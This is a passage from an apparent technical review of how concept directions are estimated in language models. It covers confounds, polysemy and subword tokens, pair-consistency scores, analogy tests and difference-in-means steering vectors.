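Wang, Lin and colleagues used projection to remove a possible frequency direction from word vectors before removing gender. They took their candidates from the main directions of variation among 1,000 strongly gendered words. They removed each candidate in turn, subtracted gender as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done, and kept the candidate whose removal made masculine and feminine words hardest to tell apart. In a test of matching pronouns to occupations, the gap in scores between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 19.7 points with the older method and 7.7 with theirs, with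 almost no loss on a general benchmark. The procedure evidently removed something related to gender, but the result doesn't establish that the direction was frequency, because they selected it by its effect on gender rather than its correlation with word counts.

Another approach is to search for pairs whose directions agree with those of the pairs already on the list. Cultural Cartography's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a programming tutorial, tests random candidates and scores how consistently the pairs point in one direction. The best candidate in its example was "vomitous" and "dense", with a score of 0.057, and the tutorial notes that none of the random pairs were very good. A person has to check the results of such a search. The search can also make a confound worse, because pairs that share the confound agree more.

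Human ratings can add information that the word lists lack. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, combined seed words with people's ratings of how dangerous or formal words are, among other scales. The resulting directions predicted ratings markedly better than those from seed words alone, especially where seed words alone did poorly. This method requires ratings for many words, from raters who can ignore the confound. If they rate "nurse" as feminine because most nurses are women, the gender direction will again include occupation.

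## Words with several meanings

Even two words that match in frequency and form can differ in their other meanings. "Queen" can refer to a monarch, a chess piece, a playing card, a bee or a rock band, while "king" has only some of these meanings. A model uses the same unembedding vector for the token "queen" in every context. When researchers subtract the vector for "king" from it, the result reflects all the meanings of both words.

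### A weighted sum of senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, worked out what a single vector contains in older word vectors such as GloVe and skip-gram. Imagine that someone goes through the training text, labels every "tie" as clothing, a drawn match or the act of tying, and trains a separate vector for each sense. The ordinary vector for "tie" is then approximately a weighted sum of the three:

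*v*("tie") ≈ α₁ *v*("tie"₁) + α₂ *v*("tie"₂) + α₃ *v*("tie"₃)

Each sense's weight is its share of the word's occurrences, so if two senses occur *f*₁ and *f*₂ times, the first has weight *f*₁/(*f*₁ + *f*₂). This follows from a simplified model of text in which a slowly changing topic determines which words are likely. In that model, we can compute a word's vector by averaging the vectors of the words around it, over all its occurrences, and applying a linear transformation that is the same for every word. If 70% of the occurrences of "tie" are about clothing, they have 70% of the weight in that average, and the linear transformation preserves the weights.

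To test the prediction, Arora and colleagues created ambiguous words. They picked pairs of words at random, replaced both words in each pair with a single made-up word throughout Wikipedia, and trained vectors for the made-up words. They already had vectors for the original words, so they could compare each new vector with the predicted sum. For GloVe, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 with either 10 or 1,000 merged pairs. It was still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. With another training method, it was 0.72 for 1,000 pairs.

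The senses of a real word are often related, unlike the meanings of randomly paired words. To test real words, the researchers built a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. The cosine similarity between a word's vector and the best-fitting combination of its sense vectors averaged 0.72 to 0.76, depending on the training method. A random vector would score about 0.1 with three senses in 300 dimensions. This is good evidence that a word's vector contains its senses, but weak evidence about their weights, because the test allowed any combination.

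Neither test used the unembedding vectors of a language model, but there is a theoretical reason to expect something similar there. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a model with far more tokens than dimensions has to build its output vectors from a smaller set of shared directions, so each token's vector is a weighted sum of the directions for its features. Their argument assumes that only a few features matter in any one context.

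### What subtraction leaves behind

Let *m* and *f* be the sense vectors for a male and a female monarch, and let *g* = *f* − *m* be the gender difference we want. Let *b* stand for the rock band, and *c*_q and *c*_k for the two chess pieces. If we ignore the cards and the bees, the weighted-sum account gives

*v*("queen") ≈ *p f* + *s b* + *r c*_q

*v*("king") ≈ *p′ m* + *r′ c*_k

*v*("queen") − *v*("king") ≈ *p g* + (*p* − *p′*) *m* + *s b* + (*r c*_q − *r′ c*_k)

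The result contains the gender difference, scaled down by *p*, and everything that doesn't cancel. The band sense of "queen" remains because "king" has no such sense. Some of the monarch meaning also remains if one word refers to monarchs in a larger share of its uses than the other.

Suppose that 60% of the uses of "queen" refer to a monarch, 25% to the band and 15% to the chess piece, while 95% of the uses of "king" refer to a monarch and 5% to the chess piece. Suppose also that each sense has a vector with four entries, each 0 or 1, for female, royalty, rock music and chess. A female monarch is (1, 1, 0, 0), a male monarch (0, 1, 0, 0), the band (0, 0, 1, 0), and either chess piece (0, 0, 0, 1).

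| | Female | Royalty | Rock music | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "queen" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| "king" | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0.60 | −0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The difference vector has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the pure gender direction, an angle of 36°. The largest error is in royalty rather than rock music. "Queen" is represented as less royal than "king" only because people use "queen" more often than "king" to mean other things.

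LLaMA-2 has separate tokens for "queen" and "Queen", so the band Queen would mostly affect the capitalized token. The chess piece, the playing card and the bee would still affect "queen".

The band is noise in the previous section's sense, and averaging over many pairs reduces it. But some extra senses recur from pair to pair. English verbs such as "answer", "walk" and "call" are also nouns, while their past-tense forms are not. If a list for the past tense contains many pairs like "walk" and "walked", its direction will also point away from nouns. Capitalization has a similar problem, because "Bill", "May" and "Apple" are often names and "bill", "may" and "apple" rarely are. Longer lists of the same kind would not remove either effect.

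### Why output tokens are harder

A language model's unembedding vectors have to produce probabilities, and this causes a problem that remains even if the weighted sum is exact. The probability that the next word is "queen" is the probability that it is "queen" the monarch, plus the probability that it is "queen" the chess piece, and so on. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Kernelized Bayesian Softmax for Text Generation*, built this assumption into a model by giving each word several output vectors and adding up the probabilities of its senses. If each sense has its own vector and gets its score from a dot product (their model uses a more elaborate similarity measure), the log-odds are

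log [P("queen" | *x*) / P("king" | *x*)] = log(e^(λ(*x*)·*f*) + e^(λ(*x*)·*c*_q)) − log(e^(λ(*x*)·*m*) + e^(λ(*x*)·*c*_k))

With only the monarch senses, this would reduce to λ(*x*)·(*f* − *m*), a dot product with the gender difference. With two senses per word, the logarithm of a sum doesn't simplify, and the sense with the highest score dominates. The scores in this table are invented:

| Context | Female monarch | Chess queen | Male monarch | Chess king | Log-odds, "queen" over "king" |
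|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Long live the" | 4 | −2 | 5 | −2 | −1.00 |
| "The most powerful piece in chess is the" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3.88 |

In the first context, the log-odds almost exactly equal the gender difference, 4 − 5 = −1. In the second, the gender difference is zero and the log-odds of 3.88 come entirely from chess.

A real model has only one vector for "queen", so its log-odds of "queen" over "king" are the dot product of the context embedding with γ("queen") − γ("king"). If the model predicts chess sentences correctly, chess contexts must affect that dot product. Suppose a chess sentence leaves "woman" and "man" equally likely. If gender had an exact direction, the measurement theorem would require the log-odds of "queen" over "king" to be zero too, but they are 3.88. The definition requires every pair to align, so one ambiguous pair is enough to make it fail. Park and colleagues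 could drop "king" and "queen" from the list, but they would also have to drop every other pair with an unmatched sense that matters in some context.

The same example shows why we cannot apply the weights of Arora and colleagues directly to output tokens. Suppose 80% of the uses of "queen" refer to a monarch and 20% to the chess piece. Averaging the two senses' vectors in these proportions would give "queen" a score of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 in the chess sentence. Adding up the probabilities of the senses requires a score of 6.0, which makes the word about 120 times as likely as a score of 1.2 would, relative to words whose scores stay the same. A well-trained model has to make up the difference, perhaps by giving chess contexts embeddings that point more strongly towards chess. Miao and colleagues also warn that a single output vector tends towards the mean of a word's clusters of contexts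 and may be far from all of them.

Such compensation has limits, and researchers call this general problem the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that a model with one output vector per word must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context if its vectors have too few dimensions for the complexity of the language. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives the parallelogram of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" as a simple example of how similarities between output vectors can prevent a model from producing the right distribution.

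### Tokens that are only pieces of words

A token can also be ambiguous because it begins other words, as "est" begins "estuary". In LLaMA-2, the French word "bas" ("low" or "down") shares its token with the start of "basil", "basin" and "basalt".

The probability of the token "bas" is then the probability of the French word plus the probabilities of the longer words that begin with it. The argument about senses therefore applies too. In an English recipe, after "Top the pizza with mozzarella and fresh", the model should give "bas" a high probability because "il" may follow to make "basil". If "low" and "bas" were a pair for English ⇒ French, an exact direction would have to classify this recipe as French.

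Park and colleagues say that this problem "cannot be handled" and adds a lot of noise to their results. It may also add a systematic error. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text is English. If the tokenizer's vocabulary has a similar mix, the French words that are single tokens will often be short strings that also occur in English words. The French side of the list would then contain more word fragments than the English side, and averaging would not remove that difference.

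"Cannot" is probably too strong, since a researcher could check the vocabulary and exclude tokens that begin many other words, though few candidates might be left. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Google's Gemma 2, "ad" is a piece of "advertisement", "admit" and "adventure", while "restaurant" is a single token that is not part of any other word. But "restaurant" is spelled the same in French, so it would be useless for this concept.

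Words that consist of several tokens, such as "princess" ("prin" + "cess"), are a separate problem. Park and colleagues leave them out. This excludes most of the dictionary, because Valois and colleagues find that in most models less than 1% of the entries in a multilingual WordNet are single tokens. The measurement theorem doesn't extend to the rest. The model produces "princess" in two steps, so its log-odds against "prince" are

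log [P("princess" | *x*) / P("prince" | *x*)] = λ(*x*)·(γ("prin") − γ("prince")) + log P("cess" | *x*, "prin")

The last term depends on the new context embedding that the model computes after "prin". Its softmax total does not cancel, so no single dot product with λ(*x*) gives the log-odds.

Valois and colleagues propose to represent a word by the ordered list of its token vectors, which they call a frame. Order matters because different words can contain the same tokens. Gemma 2 splits "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" ("half") into "mit" and "ad". Averaging the token vectors would give both words the same vector, but their frames differ. The definition of a frame requires that no token vector be a combination of the others, which was true of more than 99% of the words tested. They represent a concept as the average of the frames of words that share it.

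Frames make it possible to include "princess", but its tokens are still ambiguous. The token "ad" has the same vector in "admit", in "advertisement" and as a word on its own. "Prince" has one vector and "princess" has two, so subtracting "prince" from "princess" also requires a rule for the missing vector, and the result depends on that rule.

### Filtering and separating senses

One remedy is to leave out ambiguous words. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which compares how people and language models categorize words, counts each word's senses in WordNet, which is a simple way to check for ambiguity. Most of its words have one or two senses, but "running" has 52 and "saw" has 28.

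For word pairs, such a count is a rough guide at best. By the derivation above, a sense does no harm if it is very rare, or if the partner has a matching sense that is equally common. A count doesn't measure how common a sense is or whether the partner has a matching one, and a dictionary may not list the names of rock bands. A strict filter would also discard many pairs, and the male ⇒ female list has only 11. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 80% of common English words have several meanings, and common words are the ones that tokenizers tend to keep whole.

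It may be possible to keep ambiguous words and separate their senses. Arora and colleagues looked for about 2,000 directions such that each word's vector is approximately a sum of at most five of them. For "tie", they found directions for clothing, sports results and electrical wiring, but also one for opera singers, which seems to be a mistake. They then tested their method by giving it a word and 20 possible senses, each described by eight related words, and having it select four. On average, 65% of its selections were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses, which was about as good as non-native English speakers. This might be enough to detect the rock band sense of "queen", but subtracting a wrongly identified sense would add an error.

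The model of Miao and colleagues learns how many output vectors to give each word. Words with more meanings get more vectors, although the vectors do not have to match dictionary senses. A researcher could then pair "queen" the monarch directly with "king" the monarch. But this requires training a different kind of model, so it doesn't help find concept directions in existing ones.

### Ambiguous words in context

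Existing models compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word in a text. Svozil (2025) explains in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* that "bank" starts with the same vector in "central bank" and "river bank", but the network then changes it according to the context, and the result need not be a weighted sum of senses. Researchers can therefore take the vectors for "queen" only from sentences in which it means a monarch.

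*From Associations to Activations* (2026) describes a common method, which averages a word's internal vectors over many sentences and, if the word has several tokens, over those tokens as well. This is safer than averaging unembedding vectors, since the vector for "mit" in context already depends on the "ad" before it. But if the sentences are a random sample, the average still mixes the word's senses in proportion to their frequency. *Multi-Sense Embeddings for Language Models and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) instead clusters a token's occurrences and uses the centre of each cluster as a sense vector.

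Even when the sentences are well chosen, the vector still reflects the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this in nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, using 407 ambiguous words in sentences that people had labelled with the intended sense. They compared the models' neuron activity for the same word with different meanings, such as a financial bank and a river bank, and for different words with the same meaning. In every model, a shared spelling produced more similar activity than a shared meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared spelling and 0.076 for a shared meaning. In GPT-2, the effect of spelling weakened in later layers but did not disappear.

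The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features that are each supposed to represent one concept. Among the features active for ambiguous words, 18% to 36% responded about equally to both senses. A version with four times as many features did no better.

Ait Hou and Hwa found a way to remove part of the word form. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activity for its synonyms from the average for the word itself, then found the directions along which these differences varied most. Removing 20 of these directions, at most 1% of the total, narrowed the gap between spelling and meaning by 37% to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it. Synonyms also differ in tone and frequency, so the removed directions may contain more than spelling.

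In LLaMA-2, some attention heads (the components that move information between positions in a text) copy the meanings of words, while others copy their literal tokens. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of the meaning-copying heads to transform the model's internal vectors. They then tested the transformed vectors on analogies such as "Athens" − "Greece" + "China" = "Beijing". The nearest vector was the right answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the untransformed vectors. This improvement doesn't show that the transformed vectors are free of unwanted senses.

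Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, found that deeper layers help to distinguish senses. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, found a more complicated pattern in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between two uses of the same word. In Qwen, the median distance rose from 0.38 in early layers to 0.63 in middle layers, then fell to 0.42 in late layers. Yet the model's next-token predictions differed most in the late layers, so a small angle between two vectors doesn't mean that the model processes the two senses alike.

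To check that the late vectors still carried the distinction, Scott and colleagues replaced a vector from one sentence with the corresponding vector from the other. In Qwen, the ten most likely next tokens then matched those of the other sentence by about 24% for early layers, 66% to 69% for middle layers and 95% for late layers. The 95% overlap is expected because the final vector at the position where a model makes its prediction completely determines that prediction.

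Some of their example sentences also raise doubt about what the distances measure. In "The bank of the river was muddy", "river" comes after "bank", and these models compute each vector only from the text up to that point, so the vector for "bank" cannot reflect the river. To get the vector for a particular sense, a researcher has to put the clue first, as in "my wireless mouse", another of their examples. Even then, the senses are furthest apart in the middle layers, while the measurement theorem applies only to the last layer.

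## Whether the pairs of one concept point in one direction

By definition, the difference vectors of all of a concept's pairs must be parallel. Confounds and extra meanings keep real words from meeting this standard exactly, so researchers test whether the differences agree more than they would by chance. Nearly every concept passes when chance is estimated from random words, but some kinds of relation barely pass when it is estimated by wrongly pairing the concept's own words.

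### The leave-one-out test

Park and colleagues had 11 pairs for male ⇒ female. To test "actor" and "actress", they averaged the difference vectors of the other ten pairs, rescaled the average to length 1 and projected "actress" minus "actor" onto it, using their causal inner product. A positive projection means the pair they left out points at least partly the same way as the average of the others. They repeated this for every pair in all 27 concepts. For comparison, they projected the difference vectors of 100,000 random word pairs onto each concept direction.

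Leaving the tested pair out of the average matters most for short lists. Including it raises the cosine similarity between its difference vector and the average, even when the pairs share no direction. If *N* difference vectors have equal lengths and are all orthogonal to each other, each has a cosine similarity of 1/√*N* with their average, which is 0.30 for 11 pairs and 0.50 for the four pairs on the pronoun list. With the tested pair left out, the similarity is 0.

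For 26 of the 27 concepts, the true pairs had clearly larger projections than the random ones. The exception was thing ⇒ part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats", though the appendix gives it only as an example of concepts that failed. Park and colleagues conclude that the differences point in a common direction "up to some noise".

The amount of noise is hard to judge from the histograms, because a projection depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. Random pairs are also an easy baseline to exceed, because their projections are small relative to their length. The causal inner product rescales the unembedding vectors to have a variance of 1 in every direction. The difference between two independently chosen words then has a variance of 2 in every direction, so random projections have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, for any concept. These differences have a typical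 length of √(2 × 4,096), or about 90.

Suppose a true pair's difference is also 90 long and has a projection of 4.2, three standard deviations above the random average. It would stand out in the histogram, but its cosine similarity with the concept direction would be only about 0.05, an angle of 87°. The two words in a true pair are probably closer together than two random words, which would make the cosine similarity higher, but the projections alone don't show by how much.

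### Wrong pairs with the same average

A comparison with random words also cannot show whether partners are related to each other or the two lists only differ on average. As we saw with the shuffled gender pairs, the estimated direction is the same however the words are matched. So is the pairs' average projection onto it, which equals the length of the average difference. Leaving the tested pair out of the estimate makes the result depend somewhat on the pairing, because mismatched words tend to be further apart, but this effect shrinks as the list grows.

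Pairs such as "ant" and "black" are hardly counterfactual, but thing ⇒ colour may have passed because the second words are all colour words, which probably lie close together. Any colour minus any thing would then point roughly from the things to the colours, even if we paired "ant" with "white". Parts of things have less in common with one another, which could explain why thing ⇒ part failed.

### Concentration and consistency

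Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, proposed two scores that distinguish these cases. Let *o*ᵢ be the difference vector of pair *i*, rescaled to length 1. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine similarity between two different difference vectors:

OCS = (1/(*N*(*N* − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *o*ᵢ·*o*ⱼ

The pairing consistency score (PCS) compares the true pairs with shuffled ones. Fournier and colleagues kept the first word of every pair, shuffled the second words so that none stayed with its partner, and computed all the cosine similarities again. They then calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a random similarity from the true pairs is higher than a random one from the shuffled pairs. The score is the average over 50 shuffles:

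PCS = (1/50) Σₛ AUC(true similarities, similarities in shuffle *s*)

A score of 0.5 means the true pairs agree no better than the shuffled ones, and a score of 1 means every true similarity is higher than every shuffled one.

In an example with three pairs, "France" is at (0, 0) and "Paris" at (3, 1), "China" is at (0, 3) and "Beijing" at (3, 2), and "Canada" is at (0, 6) and "Ottawa" at (3, 6). Three pairs can be completely mismatched in only two ways.

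| Capitals paired with France, China, Canada | Differences | Cosine similarities | OCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Beijing, Ottawa (true) | (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 0) | 0.80, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Beijing, Ottawa, Paris | (3, 2), (3, 3), (3, −5) | 0.98, −0.05, −0.24 | 0.23 |
| Ottawa, Paris, Beijing | (3, 6), (3, −2), (3, −4) | −0.12, −0.45, 0.94 | 0.12 |

The average difference is (3, 0) in every row. If we compare each true similarity with each similarity in the second row, the true one is higher in 6 of 9 cases. Compared with the third row, it is higher in 8 of 9. The PCS is therefore (0.67 + 0.89)/2 = 0.78.

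Moving the capitals 27 units to the right, far from the countries, raises the OCS of the true pairs to 0.999, but the wrong pairings also reach 0.98 and 0.97. The PCS is still 0.78 because the similarities remain in the same order. A high concentration may therefore show only that the two lists are far apart.

Consistency is high when partners share content that subtraction removes. Subtracting "France" from "Paris" removes much of what is specifically French, while subtracting it from "Beijing" does not. A high PCS is therefore evidence that the partners match in ways that vary from pair to pair, but not evidence against a confound common to the whole list. If every feminine word is rarer than every masculine one, shuffling the pairs does not remove the difference in frequency.

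### Results by type of relation

Fournier and colleagues applied both scores to the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), the source of most of the lists that Park and colleagues used. It has 40 relations of 50 pairs each, in four broad types. These are the averages for skip-gram vectors trained on Google News:

| Type of relation | Example | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
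| Inflection | Singular and plural | .295 | .111 | .851 |
| Derivation | Verb and noun in "-ment" | .156 | .088 | .679 |
| Encyclopedic | Country and capital | .198 | .170 | .559 |
| Lexical | Synonyms, antonyms | .031 | .015 | .539 |

For encyclopedic relations, such as countries and capitals, most of the agreement survives shuffling. Fournier and colleagues also combined first words from one relation with second words from another, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs. For encyclopedic relations, these mismatched pairs had a higher OCS (.260) than the true pairs, perhaps because the mismatched lists were further apart. Pairs of random words had an OCS of .000. Many lists that represent no relation would therefore pass a test against random words.

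Inflectional relations do much better, and derivational ones are in between. Fifteen of Park and colleagues' 27 concepts are inflectional or derivational, so much of their result would probably hold under the stricter comparison. The one concept that failed, thing ⇒ part, is a lexical relation.

Even for inflection, the pairs are far from parallel. An OCS of .295 corresponds to an angle of 73° between two differences. Fournier and colleagues show that the average cosine similarity with the mean direction is √(1/*N* + OCS × (*N* − 1)/*N*), which is 0.56 for 50 pairs with this OCS, so only about 31% of a typical difference vector's squared length lies along the shared direction. Reporting similarity to the mean instead of similarity between pairs makes agreement in the same data look stronger.

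These are older word vectors, but the comparison also included GPT-2's token vectors, which the model uses for both input and unembedding. Their PCS was .651 for inflection and .732 for derivation, but only .513 for encyclopedic and .508 for lexical relations. Of these results, this is the closest to Park and colleagues' setting, and it suggests that a language model's output vectors may contain no consistent country ⇒ capital direction.

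However, the scores use ordinary cosine similarity, and GPT-2's pairs might agree better under another inner product. In Gemma-2B, which like GPT-2 uses the same vectors for input and output, Park and colleagues found that the ordinary dot product did not capture semantic relationships between concepts, while their causal inner product did.

### Why analogy scores can mislead

Analogy tests seem to offer simpler evidence for shared directions. If "debugging" minus "debug" plus "scream" is close to "screaming", then "debugging" minus "debug" should be similar to "screaming" minus "scream". Linzen tested this reasoning in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, using the analogy questions of Mikolov and colleagues and skip-gram vectors trained on web pages and Wikipedia.

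One control left out the first pair and chose the nearest neighbour of "scream". Across 14 categories, this averaged 24% accuracy, compared with 60% for the full method. For plurals it reached 70%, because the nearest neighbour of a singular noun is often its plural. Subtracting the difference instead of adding it still gave 45% for plurals.

The test normally excludes words from the question as answers. When Linzen let the full method choose them, the nearest word was the third word of the question ("scream" in this example) in 93% of cases.

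Linzen's other control reversed the questions, for example by asking for the city instead of the state. This flips the sign of every difference, so it cannot affect how well the differences agree. But accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, with larger falls for common capitals (from 90% to 53%) and US cities (from 69% to 17%). Cities may be a special case, since many cities belong to one state. Across categories, the changes had a correlation of 0.72 with the changes for the nearest-neighbour control. Much of the effect therefore came from how crowded the space is around each word.

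Fournier and colleagues explain these results with some algebra. Let *a* and *a*\* be the first pair, *b* and *b*\* the second, and *o*ₐ and *o*ᵦ their differences, this time not rescaled. Ignoring vector lengths, the score of the correct answer is

(*b* + *o*ₐ)·*b*\* = *b*·*b*\* + *o*ₐ·*o*ᵦ + *o*ₐ·*b*

Only the middle term measures agreement between the differences. The first term measures how similar "scream" and "screaming" already are, and it was the largest of the three on BATS. Still, the full method outperformed the controls in every category, so the differences contribute something.

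Accuracy also depends heavily on which relations a test contains. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe vectors scored 75% on earlier analogy tests but less than 30% on BATS. Fournier and colleagues report that GloVe scored 65% on inflection, 28% on encyclopedic relations, 17% on derivation and 8% on lexical relations, an average of 29%. Mikolov and colleagues' questions were probably easier because they concentrate on inflection and geography, and about a quarter of them ask for national capitals. But the relations rank differently by accuracy and by consistency. GloVe was less accurate on derivation than on encyclopedic relations, but its PCS was higher for derivation (.710 versus .623).

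### Agreement as a predictor of steering

Agreement between pairs also helps predict whether steering will work. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied 36 behaviours in the chat version of LLaMA-2. Each of their pairs is one question with two answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. For example, a question that tests for a preference for immediate rewards offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week.

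In one experiment, researchers took the difference between a model's layer 13 activations for two answers to the same question. They averaged 250 such differences into a steering vector and added it to the model's activations on 500 new questions. This made the intended answer less likely relative to the other one in about a third of cases, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Steering had larger effects, and backfired less often, when the individual differences had a higher average cosine similarity with the steering vector.

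Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer study of the same data, also found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector of all the differences for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The average vector is shorter when the differences point in different directions, because they partly cancel. If the differences all have similar lengths, ratios of 2 and 4 correspond to an OCS of about 0.25 and 0.06, so the differences are far from parallel even for the most steerable behaviours.

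Some of this disagreement is probably harmless. In the question about rewards, the answer that shows the behaviour is "B", but in other questions it is "A", so the difference between the two letters has opposite signs in these pairs. This difference lowers the agreement between pairs, but it cancels in the average if each letter marks the behaviour equally often.

When Braun added instructions or examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the differences agreed more closely, but the resulting vectors were no better at steering overall. The likely reason is that the pairs now shared the effect of the added text as well as the behaviour. Vectors built for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, although they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

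It is also unclear whether the pairing matters for the prediction. Braun found that steering also worked better when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the steering direction. That measure doesn't use the pairing, and it correlated with agreement. A comparison with shuffled pairs would show whether the true pairs add any information. Braun also acknowledges that agreement may not cause successful steering, since both could result from the model having a single direction for the behaviour.

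Other properties of the vectors have had mixed success in predicting steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship, across 50 behaviours, between steering quality and the size of the average difference between positive and negative examples. But *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found correlations of 0.86 to 0.91, in five models, between how well a concept aligns with the model's output and the largest steering effect. Pairs could point in nearly the same direction even if that direction has little influence on the output, so agreement alone doesn't guarantee that steering will work.

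### Two and three in different kinds of image

In their vision study, Sonthalia and colleagues used a leave-one-out test much like Park and colleagues' and also compared different kinds of image. For two ⇒ three, the differences agreed better than chance in 100% of tests within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits, and in 46.9% of tests between kinds, such as digits and raised fingers.

The researchers paired images by how close their vectors were. This cannot have affected the estimated directions, because they used every image once, but it did affect the individual differences they compared with those directions.

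Some models had a direction that applied to only some of the image types. In a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, the two ⇒ three direction carried over between dots and rendered spheres, with cosine similarities of 0.30 and 0.34, but not between either of these and fingers or digits. The model may represent the number of objects differently from digits. The shared direction could also represent area instead of number, because three dots or spheres of similar size cover more of an image than two.

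Among the 46 models, those with stronger agreement within kinds of image also tended to have stronger agreement between kinds (rank correlation 0.68 for two ⇒ three). Sonthalia and colleagues also used directions from one kind of image to classify images of another kind. These classifiers tended to be more accurate in models with stronger agreement between kinds (rank correlation 0.77).

### What moderate agreement means

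An average cosine similarity of 0.25 between a concept's difference vectors could come from a single direction with a lot of noise. If each difference is a shared vector of length 1 plus independent noise of length √3, two differences have an expected similarity of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25.

But the pairs could also follow four orthogonal directions, such as one for each kind of image, with a quarter of the differences pointing exactly along each. Two differences have a similarity of 1 if they come from the same group and 0 otherwise, which again averages about 0.25 for a long list. In both cases, each difference has a similarity of about 0.5 with the average difference. Both sets of pairs would easily pass a leave-one-out test against random pairs.

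To distinguish them, we can average each group separately and compare the averages. If there is one direction with independent noise, and two differences have an average similarity of *c*, the averages of two groups of *n* pairs have an expected similarity of about

*nc* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

For *c* = 0.25 and 50 pairs in each group, this is 0.94, while four separate directions would give 0. With only 5 pairs in each group it is 0.63, and a single comparison could differ a good deal from that. The 11 gender pairs are therefore too few to test reliably whether, for example, family words and job titles share a direction.

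The earlier comparison of gendered words with first names, using ten pairs of each, gave a similarity of 0.809. By this formula, noise alone would explain that result if *c* were about 0.30, which is close to the OCS for inflection. We would need to measure how well the pairs agree within each group to know whether it does.

Sometimes the pairs may not share a single concept. A wheel is part of a car, a crust is part of a loaf and a player is part of a team, but the same change may not turn each whole into its part. Low agreement among the thing ⇒ part pairs may mean that the label covers several relations, not that the model represents none of them. It could also mean that the model represents the relation in a way that subtraction can't detect.

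Beating a baseline also does not prove that a concept has a direction. Lee and colleagues point out that a statistical test can reject a particular alternative, such as random pairing, without establishing that the representation is linear. They recommend stating each claim for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. For word pairs, describing the dataset includes saying which kinds of word it contains, so a direction estimated from regular verb pairs such as "walk" and "walked" still has to be tested on irregular pairs such as "go" and "went".

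## Pairs of sentences instead of pairs of words

Some of the concepts that researchers most want to detect or control, such as truthfulness and honesty, have no useful word pairs. Most current work therefore compares prompts, short stories or other longer texts that express a concept with ones that express its opposite. Longer texts also suit the internal layers where researchers usually steer a model, because a token's vector there depends on its context. But two sentences can differ in more ways than two words.

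### The difference-in-means recipe

The usual way to turn such texts into a direction is a difference in means:

1. Collect texts that express the concept and texts that express its opposite.
2. Run each text through the model and record its vector *h* at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over many tokens.
3. Average the vectors on each side.
4. Subtract one average from the other.
5. Divide the result by its length, so that only the direction remains.

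With *n*₊ texts *x*⁺ on one side and *n*₋ texts *x*⁻ on the other, this gives

*r* = (1/*n*₊) Σ *h*(*x*⁺) − (1/*n*₋) Σ *h*(*x*⁻)

*r̂* = *r* / ‖*r*‖

To steer the model, a researcher adds *m r̂* to its vectors at that layer. A larger *m* steers more strongly, and a negative *m* steers towards the opposite.

As with word lists, the result doesn't depend on which text is paired with which. Pairs help because they put the same sentence frames on both sides. Suppose each text's vector is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the frame. If every frame appears once on each side, the frame parts cancel exactly, even with a handful of pairs. If the two sides use different frames, the average difference between the frame parts remains, however many texts there are.

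*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses simple pairs, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 subjects for each concept. Whatever the model represents about chefs largely cancels in the difference between the two sentences' representations. But all 100 pairs contrast the same two words, so any other difference between "happy" and "sad", such as word frequency, is a confound that every pair shares.

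Computing a vector with a stable direction takes more texts than computing one that classifies well. In *From Stories to Features*, vectors computed from 8 stories per side already separated new stories fairly well, with a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. But their direction depended heavily on which stories were sampled, and two vectors from different samples of 8 had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity was 0.91 to 0.93.

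### Two datasets or one template

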